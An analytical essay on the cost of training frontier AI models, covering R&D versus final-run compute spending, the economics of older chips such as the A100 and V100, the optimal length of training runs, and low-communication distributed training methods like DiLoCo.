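Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. The way outsiders make these estimates may explain why. Epoch AI inferred the training compute for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores, in effect estimating how much compute a typical developer would have needed to get the same results. This method overestimates how much compute an unusually efficient developer used, and therefore how much it spent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI instead inferred the compute from Anthropic's comment that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That avoids the bias, but the compute estimate can't then be used to check the cost.

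### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues predicted that the cost of the most expensive publicly announced model would grow by 2.4 times a year, from $40 million for GPT-4 to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Grok 4 cost more than the roughly $300 million that this trend implied for July 2025. But the record then stopped rising, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's cost estimates through July 2026 shows the record at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The trend would have put it at about $740 million by then.

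So the forecast looks too high for publicly known runs, though by less than a factor of two. It may still be right about secret runs, since a $1 billion run could easily have gone unnoticed.

The forecast was more accurate than those of some insiders. The paper cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. According to Amodei, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released two months later, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

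Training runs seem to have stopped growing partly because developers lacked chips. At Grok 4's cost per operation, $1 billion buys about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that a run of that size would occupy at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year, and it needed them to serve customers and run experiments. A single run would have tied up around half of them for three months, which You thought "would be pretty irresponsible". According to the Transformer article, another reason is that developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models than larger pretraining runs.

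### Everything before the final run

The estimates of $40 million and $500 million cover only the final run, which produces the released model, as does the $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3. Developers also use compute to test ideas, generate training data and train models that they never release.

This other work costs far more than the final runs. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents the company had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, an expense OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed the $1 billion was half of the real expense and doubled it. Together with training, that gives about $5 billion for research and development (R&D), compared with about $2 billion for inference.

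The final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced over roughly the following year, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3, cost only about $500 million, a tenth of its spending on R&D compute and 7% of its spending on all compute. These figures are approximate because the documents date from September 2024 and contain projections for the last quarter of the year. But even if Epoch AI was wrong to double the research item, final runs were still only about 12% of R&D compute spending.

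Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of the models they had released:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
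| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals for the Chinese companies are reliable, but the costs of their final runs are estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu also had to guess the utilisation in reinforcement learning, which they put at 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make the same number of operations considerably more expensive.

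These results make the 2024 paper's allowance for experiments look too small. The paper's factor of 2.2 implies that the final run uses about 45% of the compute that goes into a model, whereas the three companies used between 10% and 23% of their R&D compute on final runs. The two measures differ somewhat, because a company's R&D also includes research for models that it will release years later or not at all. If the cost of all that research were counted toward the released models, compute would make up a larger share of their development cost than the paper estimated, and staff a smaller one.

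The split could also help companies that are behind. Denain and Wu point out that a developer that can learn what works from the leaders should be able to skip much of the experimentation and spend more of its compute on final runs. The evidence for this is thin, since MiniMax fits the idea but Z.ai doesn't.

More recent company figures separate R&D from inference but do not separate final training runs from other R&D. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

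Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing shows that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports. Epoch AI had earlier used leaked figures to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and $2.7 billion on compute for inference that year. The total of $6.8 billion is within 8% of the prospectus figure, which is some reason to trust the leaked OpenAI figures as well.

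Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% went to serving paying customers and at least 66% ($5.93 billion) to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic's inference share is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing when a cloud company such as Amazon sells access to Claude, but OpenAI did not pay for computing under its equivalent arrangements before 2026.

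Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, that much compute costs about $140 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in those six months. Even at 10% utilisation, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, a single model would account for less than a tenth of that spending.

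## Whether older chips cost ten times as much

CSET's tenfold figure comes from an economic model in an appendix to Khan and Mann's *AI Chips* (2020). The model estimates the cost of manufacturing one GPU design at each process node and adds the cost of the electricity the chip would use over three years. In his companion brief, Khan concludes that chips made with state-of-the-art technology are at least ten times as cost-effective over that period as similar chips made with old technology.

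The brief also gives a larger range, 100 to 10,000 times, which is the tenfold gap multiplied by the advantage of AI chips over general-purpose processors (CPUs). Developers don't train frontier models on CPUs, so only the tenfold gap matters here.

### How the model works

The hypothetical GPU has the specifications of NVIDIA's P100, a training chip from 2016 with a die of about 610 square millimetres, according to DVHardware. Khan and Flynn (2020) chart the results in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* and explain that the design has 90.7 billion transistors at every node. An older node therefore needs a larger die, or several dies, to do the same job.

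Factories make chips on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across, so a chip's price is the wafer's price divided by the number of chips it yields. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, a news report on the model, reproduces the prices for the four newest nodes. The row for chips per wafer is the wafer price divided by the chip price.

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
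| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Factory investment used up per wafer | $993 | $1,494 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

Wafers for older chips are cheap mainly because the factories that make them have already lost most of their value. The rest of the wafer price, which covers all other costs and the manufacturer's profit, is three times the factory investment at every node, so it appears to have been calculated with a fixed multiplier rather than estimated separately for each node.

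The chip costs almost the same at 5 nm as at 7 nm, and only 39% more at 16 nm. Manufacturing costs therefore cannot explain a tenfold gap, at least between recent nodes. The summary of the full CSET report attributes the gap to the cost of the electricity that older chips use, which soon becomes unaffordable.

The gap also depends on how old the older chips are. Khan and Flynn's chart goes back to 90 nm, which reached mass production in 2003. Buteau's *Compute Is Not a Commodity* summarises a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu that cites a 33-fold gap between leading and trailing nodes. Buteau warns that this number depends on the reference chip, the electricity price and how heavily the owner uses the chip.

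### Which chips count as old

Every column in the table falls within Khan's 16 nm definition of state-of-the-art. When people now talk about training on outdated hardware, they mean the V100, the A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. These chips also meet that definition, so the tenfold figure does not apply to them.

Under the model, the cost penalty for using a chip one node behind is small. According to the same news report, a 5 nm chip uses 30% less power than a 7 nm chip of equal speed, so the 7 nm chip uses about 43% more. Even if electricity were the only cost, the older chip would cost about 43% more to use.

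The definition also hides large differences in performance per dollar. The P100 is a 16 nm chip, and Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch price. Much of that gain came from tensor cores and other design changes, which the CSET model leaves out because it keeps the design fixed.

A tenfold gap in price-performance between AI chips is possible. At the growth rates Epoch AI reports, 32% to 49% a year, it takes about six to eight years to develop. But this compares each chip at its launch price, and buyers don't have to pay that much for an eight-year-old chip.

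### Manufacturing cost and market price

The model's other weakness is that it prices chips close to what they cost to make. At 16 nm, a wafer costs $3,984 and would yield about 71 dies the size of the P100's, so the silicon in a real P100 would cost about $56. Epoch AI gives the P100's price in 2016 as $5,700. The difference pays for memory, packaging, design and NVIDIA's profit.

Running a P100 at its full 300 watts for three years takes about 7,900 kilowatt-hours, or $790 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 14 times the cost of the silicon but only 14% of the price of the chip. Electricity is therefore most of the cost in a model that counts only the silicon, but not for a buyer paying NVIDIA's price.

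Electricity matters even less for newer chips. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Three years of electricity for the chip alone costs about $1,840 at the same rate. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* prices a 400-megawatt data centre over three years and counts electricity among the "rounding errors" compared with hardware and construction.

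With market prices in the model, the cost gap between recent generations is modest. If an A100 costs $12,000 and an H100 costs $26,000, and both run at full power for three years, the A100 costs about 1.5 times as much per operation. Pricing both chips at the model's silicon cost raises the ratio only to about 1.8.

There is a reasonable case for using manufacturing cost, because CSET was interested in what countries could do, and a government that makes its own chips doesn't pay NVIDIA's profit margin. Electricity would therefore be a large part of its costs. This supports using CSET's cost model for national chip industries, but not for estimating what a company pays to train an AI model.

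### Electricity per operation

Older chips use more electricity for the same work. At equal utilisation, an A100 uses 1.8 times as much electricity per operation as an H100, and a V100 uses 3.4 times as much, based on each chip's peak 16-bit speed per watt.

Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply an electricity cost of 16 cents per H100-hour, including power for servers and cooling as well as the chip. If these overheads are proportional to chip power, an hour's electricity would cost about 9 cents for an A100 and 7 cents for a V100.

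For the example run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, electricity costs about $6 million on H100s, $10 million on A100s and $19 million on V100s. Using V100s instead of H100s therefore adds $13 million in electricity, compared with a total cost of $70 million for the run on H100s at $2 per chip-hour. Electricity sets a minimum cost for using old chips, but that minimum is too low to make chips of this age prohibitively expensive.

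### When an older chip pays

A developer choosing between two chips needs to compare the price of useful work. The older chip is cheaper if

Older chip's hourly price / (its peak speed × its utilisation) < newer chip's hourly price / (its peak speed × its utilisation)

An A100 has 32% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, so at equal utilisation it makes a training run cheaper only if it rents for less than about a third of the H100's price. A V100 has to rent for less than an eighth of the H100's price, while a B200 is worth renting at up to 2.3 times that price.

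These thresholds favour the older chips because they are calculated as if everyone trained in 16 bits. The H100 can also train with 8-bit numbers, and in the GPT-3 benchmark it was eventually about six times as fast as the A100. For a developer who can get that speedup, training on an A100 is cheaper only if it rents for less than about a sixth of the H100's price.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices cloud companies post for renting GPUs. The table applies the index's median on-demand prices for November 2026 to the example run, assuming 40% utilisation on every chip. The break-even price is the hourly price at which the run would cost the same as on H100s.

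| Chip | Chip-hours (millions) | Price per hour | Break-even price | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 278 | $0.99 | $0.50 | $275 million |
| A100 | 111 | $1.94 | $1.24 | $216 million |
| H100 | 35 | $3.92 | – | $138 million |
| B200 | 15 | $7.99 | $8.92 | $123 million |

Neither older chip makes the run cost ten times as much as the H100 does. The A100 makes it 57% more expensive, and even the V100, which went on sale in 2017, only doubles the cost.

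The V100's cost disadvantage is probably larger in practice, because its smaller memory and slower links would lower its utilisation on a large model. At 25% utilisation instead of 40%, the run would cost $440 million, or 3.2 times as much as on H100s. In the table's least favourable comparison, the V100 costs about 4.5 times as much as a B200 that gets the full benefit of 8-bit numbers, at equal utilisation, and the ratio would reach ten only if several unfavourable assumptions were combined.

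Rental prices for older chips seem to follow memory bandwidth more closely than arithmetic speed. An A100 rents for $1.94, while an H100 does more than three times the arithmetic for twice the price. But the A100 has 60% of the H100's memory bandwidth at 49% of the price, and the V100 has 27% of the bandwidth at 25% of the price. One explanation is that many customers don't need the faster arithmetic, since some work depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory. Older chips are a fair deal for that work but a poor one for training.

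### How far to trust the rental prices

Posted prices are a rough guide to what a large developer would pay. Sarı's index leaves out negotiated contracts, combines different versions of the same chip, and takes each median from a different set of providers. For the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, listings ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. According to the index, its pre-2020 chips are available mostly from small cloud companies, which seem unlikely to be able to supply the roughly 160,000 V100s needed to finish the run in 73 days.

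The market was also unusually tight in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes high prices and "almost no availability" early in the year. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, H100 contract prices had fallen to $1.45–2.00 an hour by November 2025 but were back to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. On-demand H100s had been sold out since February.

At $2.40 an hour, near the middle of the April range, the example run costs $84 million on H100s. For the run to cost less on A100s, they would have to rent for under 76 cents an hour, below even the V100's posted price. A developer with access to H100 contracts therefore has little reason to rent A100s on demand.

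The H100 is itself becoming an older chip, and estimates of its cost relative to the B200 differ. At Sarı's prices, it costs 12% more per operation than the B200. SemiAnalysis lists composite prices of $2.82 for the H100 and $3.68 for the B200, at which the H100 costs 74% more per operation. Both gaps are far less than tenfold, but the larger one would add tens of millions of dollars to the example run.

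These comparisons assume that the developer can choose between older and newer chips. Competition from newer chips limits A100 rental prices only if customers could rent the newer chips instead. A developer that cannot get H100s because of export controls or a shortage has to pay the going rate for A100s, and many such developers bidding at once would push that rate up.

### The study of Brazil and Mexico

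Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) priced a complete training project on H100s and on the older A100s in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, which examines whether Brazil and Mexico could afford to train their own language models. They chose a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's and 6% of the example run, and compared the chips over 90 and 150 days.

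They calculated how many chips each option needed, assuming 55.2% utilisation throughout. They then costed the chips as if bought outright, at $33,000 for an H100 and $12,000 for an A100, and added 30% for the rest of the servers and the cost of electricity. The H100 options came to $8–14 million and the A100 options to $19–32 million. Every option was within their spending limit of $52 million. They concluded that the choice of chip mattered far more than the price of electricity.

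The cost gap depends on Malagon and colleagues' claim that an A100 delivers about a sixth of an H100's speed. They gave the H100 a peak of 2,000 trillion operations per second and the A100 a peak of 312 trillion, but NVIDIA's datasheets list the first as an 8-bit speed and the second as a 16-bit speed. With 16-bit numbers on both, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast.

The next table repeats their calculation for Mexico with the 16-bit speed for both chips.

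| Option | Published cost | Cost with 16-bit speeds |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | $13.9 million | $28 million |
| H100, 150 days | $8.4 million | $17 million |
| A100, 90 days | $32.5 million | $32.5 million |
| A100, 150 days | $19.6 million | $19.6 million |

On equal terms, using A100s costs about 16% more, not 130% more. It takes 3.2 times as many chips, but each costs only slightly more than a third as much.

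The original comparison's figure of $8–14 million is probably too low. It assumes 55.2% utilisation at 8 bits, which means that each H100 sustains about 1,100 trillion operations per second. That is more than twice what Meta's engineers got in 16-bit training, and a larger share of the 8-bit peak than NVIDIA's engineers reached with the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3. A first national project is unlikely to do better than they did. The comparison still has some basis, because only the H100 can train in 8 bits and the sixfold gap matches the GPT-3 benchmark results.

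Malagon and colleagues charged the full price of the hardware to a single run, which makes the 150-day options look much cheaper because a slower schedule needs fewer chips. If they had charged only the share of a four-year hardware life that the run uses up, the hardware for the 90-day H100 option would cost about $0.9 million, and stretching the schedule would save nothing. The full price is still the right one for a government that owns no chips and has to buy them, though it would also have a working cluster afterwards.

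The other problem is Brazil's import duty, which Malagon and colleagues put at 16% and say adds several million dollars to large projects. Yet they report nearly identical hardware costs for the two countries, with Brazil's slightly lower. Applying the duty would add about $2 million to the 90-day H100 option and $5 million to the 90-day A100 option.

### Developers that already own old chips

A developer that bought A100s in 2021 can't get its money back by leaving them idle, so the relevant cost now is the electricity, data centre space, repairs and staff needed to keep them running.

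On that basis, old chips look much better. Using an A100 is cheaper than renting H100s at $3.92 an hour if the A100 costs less than $1.24 an hour to run, and electricity accounts for only about 9 cents of that. For a V100, the limit is 50 cents, including 7 cents for electricity. If H100s rent for $2 an hour, the limits fall to 63 cents for the A100 and 25 cents for the V100. Hosting costs vary too much to say in general whether old chips are cheaper, but the A100's limit leaves a good deal of room for them.

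As one would expect, companies keep older chips in service. IFP notes that some of the largest AI data centres in the United States still use Hopper chips.

Using chips it already owns still costs the developer the rent it could charge for them. Matching one H100-hour takes about 3.2 A100-hours, which would bring in $6.15 at Sarı's posted price, while the H100-hour costs $3.92. The developer could therefore save money by renting out its A100s and renting H100s instead, but only if it kept the A100s rented out more than about 64% of the time and could find enough H100s, which have often been unavailable.

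If a developer has run out of power, even a free A100 running on cheap electricity takes up power that a newer chip could use more efficiently. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year, while their energy efficiency has improved by only about a third a year. A data centre with a fixed grid connection gets about 1.8 times as much computation per watt from H100s as from A100s, and about 2.9 times as much from B200s.

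## How chips set the length of a training run

Even if a developer can afford to train on old chips, the run may take too long. With 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation, the example run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 32 days on B200s, 73 on H100s, 232 on A100s and 579 on V100s. A V100 run that started in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, would finish in February 2027.

Even that estimate is probably optimistic. At 25% utilisation, which may be more realistic for V100s, the run would take 926 days, or about two and a half years.

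### How long real runs last

Frontier training runs usually last a few months (GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days), and they have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time for 38 frontier language models released after 2020 grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval: 1.3 to 1.5), which means it doubled about every two years.

Much smaller runs can take just as long. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open training run on 2 September and gave 1 December as the end of pretraining. With 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, the run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the example run. About 800 H100s at 40% utilisation could do that in three months. Developers seem to choose a schedule of a few months and then look for enough chips to meet it, so slow chips are a problem mainly for developers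 who can't get more.

### Why a long run loses value

While a long run is under way, researchers elsewhere find better training methods and chipmakers release better chips, but the run can't easily use either. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) used this to derive a limit on how long a run should last.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed date by which the model must be ready. What the developer wants is effective compute, which counts an operation double if better algorithms make it achieve twice as much. Effective compute per dollar grows at a continuous rate g. If the run starts L years before the deadline, it is stuck with the chips and methods of that day, which are only e^(−gL) times as good as those available at the deadline. It then runs for L years, so the total is proportional to

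L × e^(−gL)

The slope of this expression is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL). It is positive as long as L is below 1/g, which means that starting earlier helps, and negative after that. The best length is therefore

L = 1/g

The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, at the high end of estimates. The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79, so the best length for a training run is 1/1.79 = 0.56 years, or 6.7 months.

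The limit on a run's useful length depends heavily on what the developer expects to improve. Using 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a limit of 3.6 years if only hardware improves, 1.2 years if algorithms improve too, and 6.5 months if budgets also grow. Epoch AI later updated the second case, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, and got 8.6 months. Frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027 if they kept getting longer at the same pace. If algorithms instead improve sixfold a year, the limit falls to 5.7 months.

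The next table shows how much better algorithms would get during the example run, at sixfold a year.

| Chip (20,000 of each) | Length of run | Algorithmic improvement by the end |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 32 days | 1.2 times |
| H100 | 73 days | 1.4 times |
| A100 | 232 days | 3.1 times |
| V100 | 579 days | 17 times |

By the time the V100 run finished, better algorithms would let a developer starting afresh get the same result with only a seventeenth as many operations. The owner of the V100s would get the model sooner by waiting 213 days to start, during which the chips could do other work. The run would then take only 204 days and finish 162 days earlier than if it had started at once.

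With the A100, the developer loses much less, only about 1% of the possible effective compute, because the 232-day run is close to the 204 days that the formula recommends at the sixfold rate, and the total changes very little near its peak. However, a competitor with 20,000 H100s could start 159 days later, finish on the same day, and get 2.2 times as much effective compute from the same number of operations.

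The flat peak also helps explain why real runs are shorter than the limit. With the same chips and the same deadline, a 90-day run gets 77% of the effective compute of a 204-day run, and the chips are free for other work for nearly four months before it starts.

### What developers can change midway

The formula assumes that nothing about a run can improve once it starts, which is too strict for hardware. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress, with some engineering effort. Sevilla and colleagues found that this removes the reason to wait for a bigger budget, because the developer can spend new money as it arrives. In May 2026 they added a case in which hardware and algorithms improve, budgets grow, and the developer can upgrade the chips midway. The best length for a run rose from 6.5 to 10.2 months.

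Algorithms are harder to replace during a run than chips. A developer can change the data or the learning rate partway through, and can apply new reinforcement learning methods to a model that has finished pretraining, but the network's basic design is largely fixed from the start. Algorithms account for most of the growth in the calculation above, so being able to upgrade the chips relaxes the limit on the run's length but doesn't remove it.

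The other assumptions are also doubtful. Chips improve in jumps every year or two, so waiting three months often doesn't get the developer a better chip. A cluster is still useful after the run, although the formula treats it as used up. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who rents has a reason to wait until the last moment and then use an enormous number of chips briefly.

A 2023 student project, *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, checked the theory against 95 real runs. The chips were on average 2.5 years old, which roughly halved the performance that developers got per dollar. The project also reports that researchers in the EleutherAI online community said they didn't plan around future hardware because it was too hard to predict. It concluded that developers do not choose run lengths the way the theory describes, though the longest run in its data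 lasted six months, which was within all but the tightest of the limits.

Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but that a limit of about a year should still hold. That seems right. The formula doesn't describe how companies plan very well, but it is a reasonable guide to which plans would be foolish. It rules out the 579-day run under almost any plausible rate of algorithmic progress, but not the 232-day one.

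For leading chips since the V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. By that measure, the last frontier model trained on the A100 would have been published around 2024, and the last one trained on the H100 would be coming out now.

### Using more of the older chips

Developers can compensate for slow chips by using more of them. This table shows how many are needed to finish the example run in 73 days at 40% utilisation.

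| Chip | Number needed | Power drawn by the chips |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 8,800 | 9 MW |
| H100 | 20,000 | 14 MW |
| A100 | 63,000 | 25 MW |
| V100 | 158,000 | 47 MW |

A cluster of 63,000 A100s would be about 2.5 times as large as the one OpenAI used for GPT-4. There is no comparable precedent for a cluster of 158,000 V100s.

Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply that servers, networking and cooling bring total power to about 1.8 times what the chips draw. That would put the V100 cluster at 85 megawatts and the H100 cluster at 25. A large company can obtain 85 megawatts, but a run the size of Grok 4's is ten times larger and would need about 850 megawatts, the output of a large power station, to finish in the same time on V100s.

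#### Communication

Chips can share a training run in several ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips processes part of the data with its own copy of the model, and the groups then average the changes they calculate. Developers can also divide the model, by splitting each matrix across chips or by putting different layers or experts on different chips. The more finely they divide the work, the more data each chip has to move per operation.

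In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) simulated training to find the largest three-month run that keeps utilisation above 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For ordinary dense models, the limit was 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on V100s, 3 × 10²⁸ on A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ on H100s.

The V100's limit is much lower than the H100's, even though an eight-chip V100 server has about as much network bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. Each server needs a piece of work of a certain minimum size, or it spends more time moving numbers than multiplying them. A V100 run has to cut the work into eight times as many pieces, but the minimum size for a V100 server is only about half that for an H100 server, so the V100 reaches its limit sooner.

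Even so, the V100 limit is 60 times the size of the example run and six times the size of Grok 4's, so in principle communication doesn't prevent training a frontier model on V100s.

How fast chips train a model depends a good deal on the engineering. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes tests by EUROPA, a European consortium, on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany designed for general scientific use. JUPITER's GH200 chips contain the same generation of GPU as the H100, but each has only about 25 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to other servers. EUROPA tested a mixture-of-experts model with 33 billion active parameters on 384 of these chips. At first each chip processed 90 tokens per second. After the engineers reworked the software, partly to cut communication between chips and overlap the rest with computation,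 each chip processed about 1,300.

Utilisation rose from about 2% to 26%, assuming six operations per parameter per token. These figures come from speed tests rather than a complete run, but they show how badly a cluster of good chips can perform before anyone has tuned the software to its network. Tuning is harder for a developer with eight times as many chips and slower links.

#### Batch size

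A training algorithm processes a batch of data, adjusts the parameters, and moves on to the next batch. It can't start a step until it has finished the one before, so the only way to use more chips at once is to give each step more work. Larger batches do this, but only up to a point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier research:

Improvement per step = maximum improvement / (1 + B₀/B)

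Here B is the batch size and B₀ is the "noise scale", which measures how much the calculated adjustment varies from one sample of data to another. When B equals B₀, a step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so the developer pays for twice the arithmetic per step and gets a third more progress. Each further doubling adds less.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume a batch of 4 million tokens. At that size, the example run's 21 trillion tokens require 5.25 million steps, and finishing in 73 days means completing one every 1.2 seconds. All 158,000 V100s would have to do their share of each step and combine the results in that time.

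Nobody knows exactly how fast the useful batch size grows as models improve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume in their main results that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. DeepSeek's researchers reported something closer to the cube root, which would raise the H100's limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The limits are therefore useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates, which are precise enough for a run as small as the example.

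#### Hardware failures

The simulation does not account for chip failures, which become a serious problem in a large cluster. In ordinary training, every chip waits for the others at each step, so one failure can stop them all.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of them. The run was still productive more than 90% of the time, so each interruption took up at most about 19 minutes on average.

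If V100s failed at the same rate per chip as H100s, a cluster of 158,000 would be interrupted every 19 minutes. A developer who needed 19 minutes to recover each time would lose about half the cluster's time. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 63,000 A100s would be interrupted every 48 minutes, and 19-minute recoveries would take up a little over a quarter of its time. These are upper estimates, and faster recovery would reduce the losses a great deal. The real failure rate of V100s could be higher or lower, because they are simpler chips than H100s but any still in service are old.

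### Linking weaker chips more tightly

Developers can get more out of weak chips by connecting them better. Google's TPU v4 is slightly slower than an A100, yet the run cited earlier, which used 6,144 of them, achieved higher utilisation than Meta did with H100s. Huawei also relies on this approach, joining hundreds of its Ascend chips into one system.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculations suggest that faster links between servers can stop bandwidth from limiting a training run. They compared ordinary H100 servers with a version NVIDIA sells that has 4.5 times as much bandwidth between servers. The faster links let developers split the model into pieces small enough to stay in each processor's fast internal memory. The next limit is latency, the delay before even the smallest message arrives, which matters only above about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

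Better links cost money and power, however, and they do nothing to reduce the number of chips that can fail.

### Training across sites with little communication

The opposite approach is to make the chips communicate less. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains a full copy of the model on its own data for many steps, then sends only the difference between its starting and current parameters. A second algorithm averages the differences from all the sites, uses the result to update the shared model, and sends the updated model back to each site.

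Sites that synchronise every 100 steps instead of every step send a hundredth as much data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's inventors left up to 500 steps between synchronisations with only a small loss of quality. Later versions of DiLoCo send the parameters in sections, so the sites can keep training while the data travels.

A variant from April 2026 also deals with failures. In ordinary DiLoCo, every site still has to wait for the slowest. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google let each group of chips carry on at its own pace while a central program merged the updates from whichever groups were ready. The team simulated how much of a cluster's time would go to useful work if each chip failed once a year:

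| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One group, all chips stop at a failure | 72% | 27% |
| One group, continues without the failed part | 88% | 58% |
| Eight decoupled groups | 98% | 88% |

The first column is close to the V100 cluster in size. The simulation assumes a failure rate per chip nearly six times what Meta saw, but it also assumes that the system reorganises itself within tens of seconds, much faster than the 19 minutes above. The team actually used only thousands of chips, so the results for larger numbers are predictions.

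*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also tested the method on real links, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. In other experiments, the team combined two generations of TPU in one run without losing quality. This may be the most useful result for a company with a mixed stock of chips, because it can use its old chips alongside new ones instead of replacing them.

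It is less clear how much DiLoCo reduces model quality. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* finds that a well-tuned version improves faster with model size than ordinary data-parallel training, and that it works best with larger batches, which would ease the batch-size problem. But Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. To compensate, the owner of the V100s would need about 237,000 of them instead of 158,000. If the same trend continued to 10,000 sites, training would take six times as many operations.

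*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest well-documented run of this kind over the ordinary internet. Volunteers who could join and leave freely trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. They synchronised every 30 steps and compressed the updates by a factor of more than 146. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on several other tests.

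By the usual rule, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 1% of the example run's compute and a thousandth of Grok 4's. Its participants also had excellent hardware, since the organisers expected each to bring at least eight B200s. The run is good evidence that developers can manage with slow links, but it didn't test whether they can manage with slow chips.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes the record. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025, and in March 2026 it began retraining the model in public. Parameter count alone doesn't determine which run was larger, because training compute also depends on the number of tokens.

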